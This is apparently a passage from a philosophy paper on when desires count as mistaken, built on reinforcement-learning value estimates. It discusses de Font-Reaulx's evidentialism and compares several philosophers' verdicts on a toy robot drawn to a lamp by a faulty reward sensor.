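E[ o | s, a, s′ ] = u_θ*(s, a, s′)

For every kind of step, the signal o must on average equal the step's basic value, u_θ*. If the agent also keeps a separate table entry for each state and the usual conditions for convergence hold, its estimates converge to the long-run basic value. De Font-Reaulx states this for the best policy. An agent that follows another fixed policy would learn that policy's basic value instead. Standard reinforcement learning is the special case in which o always equals u_θ*.

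Random errors in the reward signal do no lasting harm. If an apple has a basic value of 3 and the signal is 2 or 4 with equal probability, the average is 3 and the estimate ends up correct. Systematic errors, however, make the estimates settle on the wrong values. In de Font-Reaulx's example, basic value depends on healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar. Suppose the signal is therefore only 1 for the apple, but 5 for a cake with a basic value of −2. The estimates settle at 1 and 5 instead of 3 and −2. The person chooses the cake, enjoys it exactly as much as they expected and has no temporal-difference error to learn from. Their desire for the cake matches its reward but is 7 higher than its basic value.

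This is the same pattern as a misspecified reward, with θ* in place of what the designer intended. But a designer can say what the robot's reward was supposed to achieve, and it is less clear who or what determines that a person's basic value is healthy eating.

De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, which is to regulate motivation in proportion to its size. He denies that this definition commits him to real value in the world. For example, we can explain everything a man called Kurt does by saying he optimizes for holiness, even if nothing is holy. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether anything in the world makes value estimates accurate.

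The sugar example depends on that open question. Someone whose basic value was sweetness could receive the same signals, learn the same estimates and choose the same cake without making a mistake. Reading about calories would help only someone who already took calories as evidence against the cake, and a person learning from the sugar signal alone would come to take them as evidence for it. Evidentialism explains how a rewarding desire could be mistaken, but we need to know what basic value is before we can tell whether anyone has such a desire.

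### The robot at the lamp

These views imply different verdicts about the robot, especially if the reward itself is faulty. In the second case below, a broken sensor gives a reward of 10 in the lamp room and 0 in the charger room, and the robot's estimates match these rewards. We assume that the robot's goal is a full battery when applying the goal-based view, and that basic value lies in charging when applying evidentialism.

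| View | Lamp gives 0, robot expects 8: is its desire for the lamp mistaken? | Lamp gives 10, robot expects 10: is it mistaken? |
|---|---|---|
| Russell | It does not want the lamp | No |
| Wittgenstein | Not because of the missing reward | No |
| Arpaly and Schroeder | It does not want the lamp, but its expectation is false | No |
| Pober | Yes | No |
| Juechems and Summerfield | Yes, about the means | Yes, about the means |
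| Aronowitz | Yes, unless it is ambivalent | No, unless it is ambivalent |
| De Font-Reaulx | Yes | Yes |

If only a reward of 10 ends the robot's search, then by Russell's definitions the robot wanted the charger even while heading for the lamp. Arpaly and Schroeder reach a similar conclusion because the robot would learn to repeat charging. For Wittgenstein, a desire to reach the lamp room is fulfilled when the robot gets there. Finding no reward may be a reason to regret the desire, but it does not change what the desire was for.

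Aronowitz's argument makes no difference if the designer chose the robot's lamp and charger features to suit its task. But if the robot used to dust lamps and still sorts rooms by whether they contain one, it might be ambivalent between its old job and its new one, and could resolve the conflict in favour of dusting lamps.

With the broken sensor, the robot gets all the reward it expects, so its desire for the lamp is not mistaken if reward settles what it really wants. The desire is mistaken on the goal-based view, because the lamp leaves the battery as empty as before, and on evidentialism, because the signal is biased. Both conclusions depend on my assumptions about the robot's goal or basic value. If its goal were the sensor's signal, going to the lamp would be right.

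The designer intended the robot to charge, but that is a fact about what the designer wants. The robot has its estimates, its selection rule and the signal from the sensor, and none of them represents a full battery as distinct from the signal. To say that the robot really wants to charge, we would have to find something in the robot itself that makes charging its aim.
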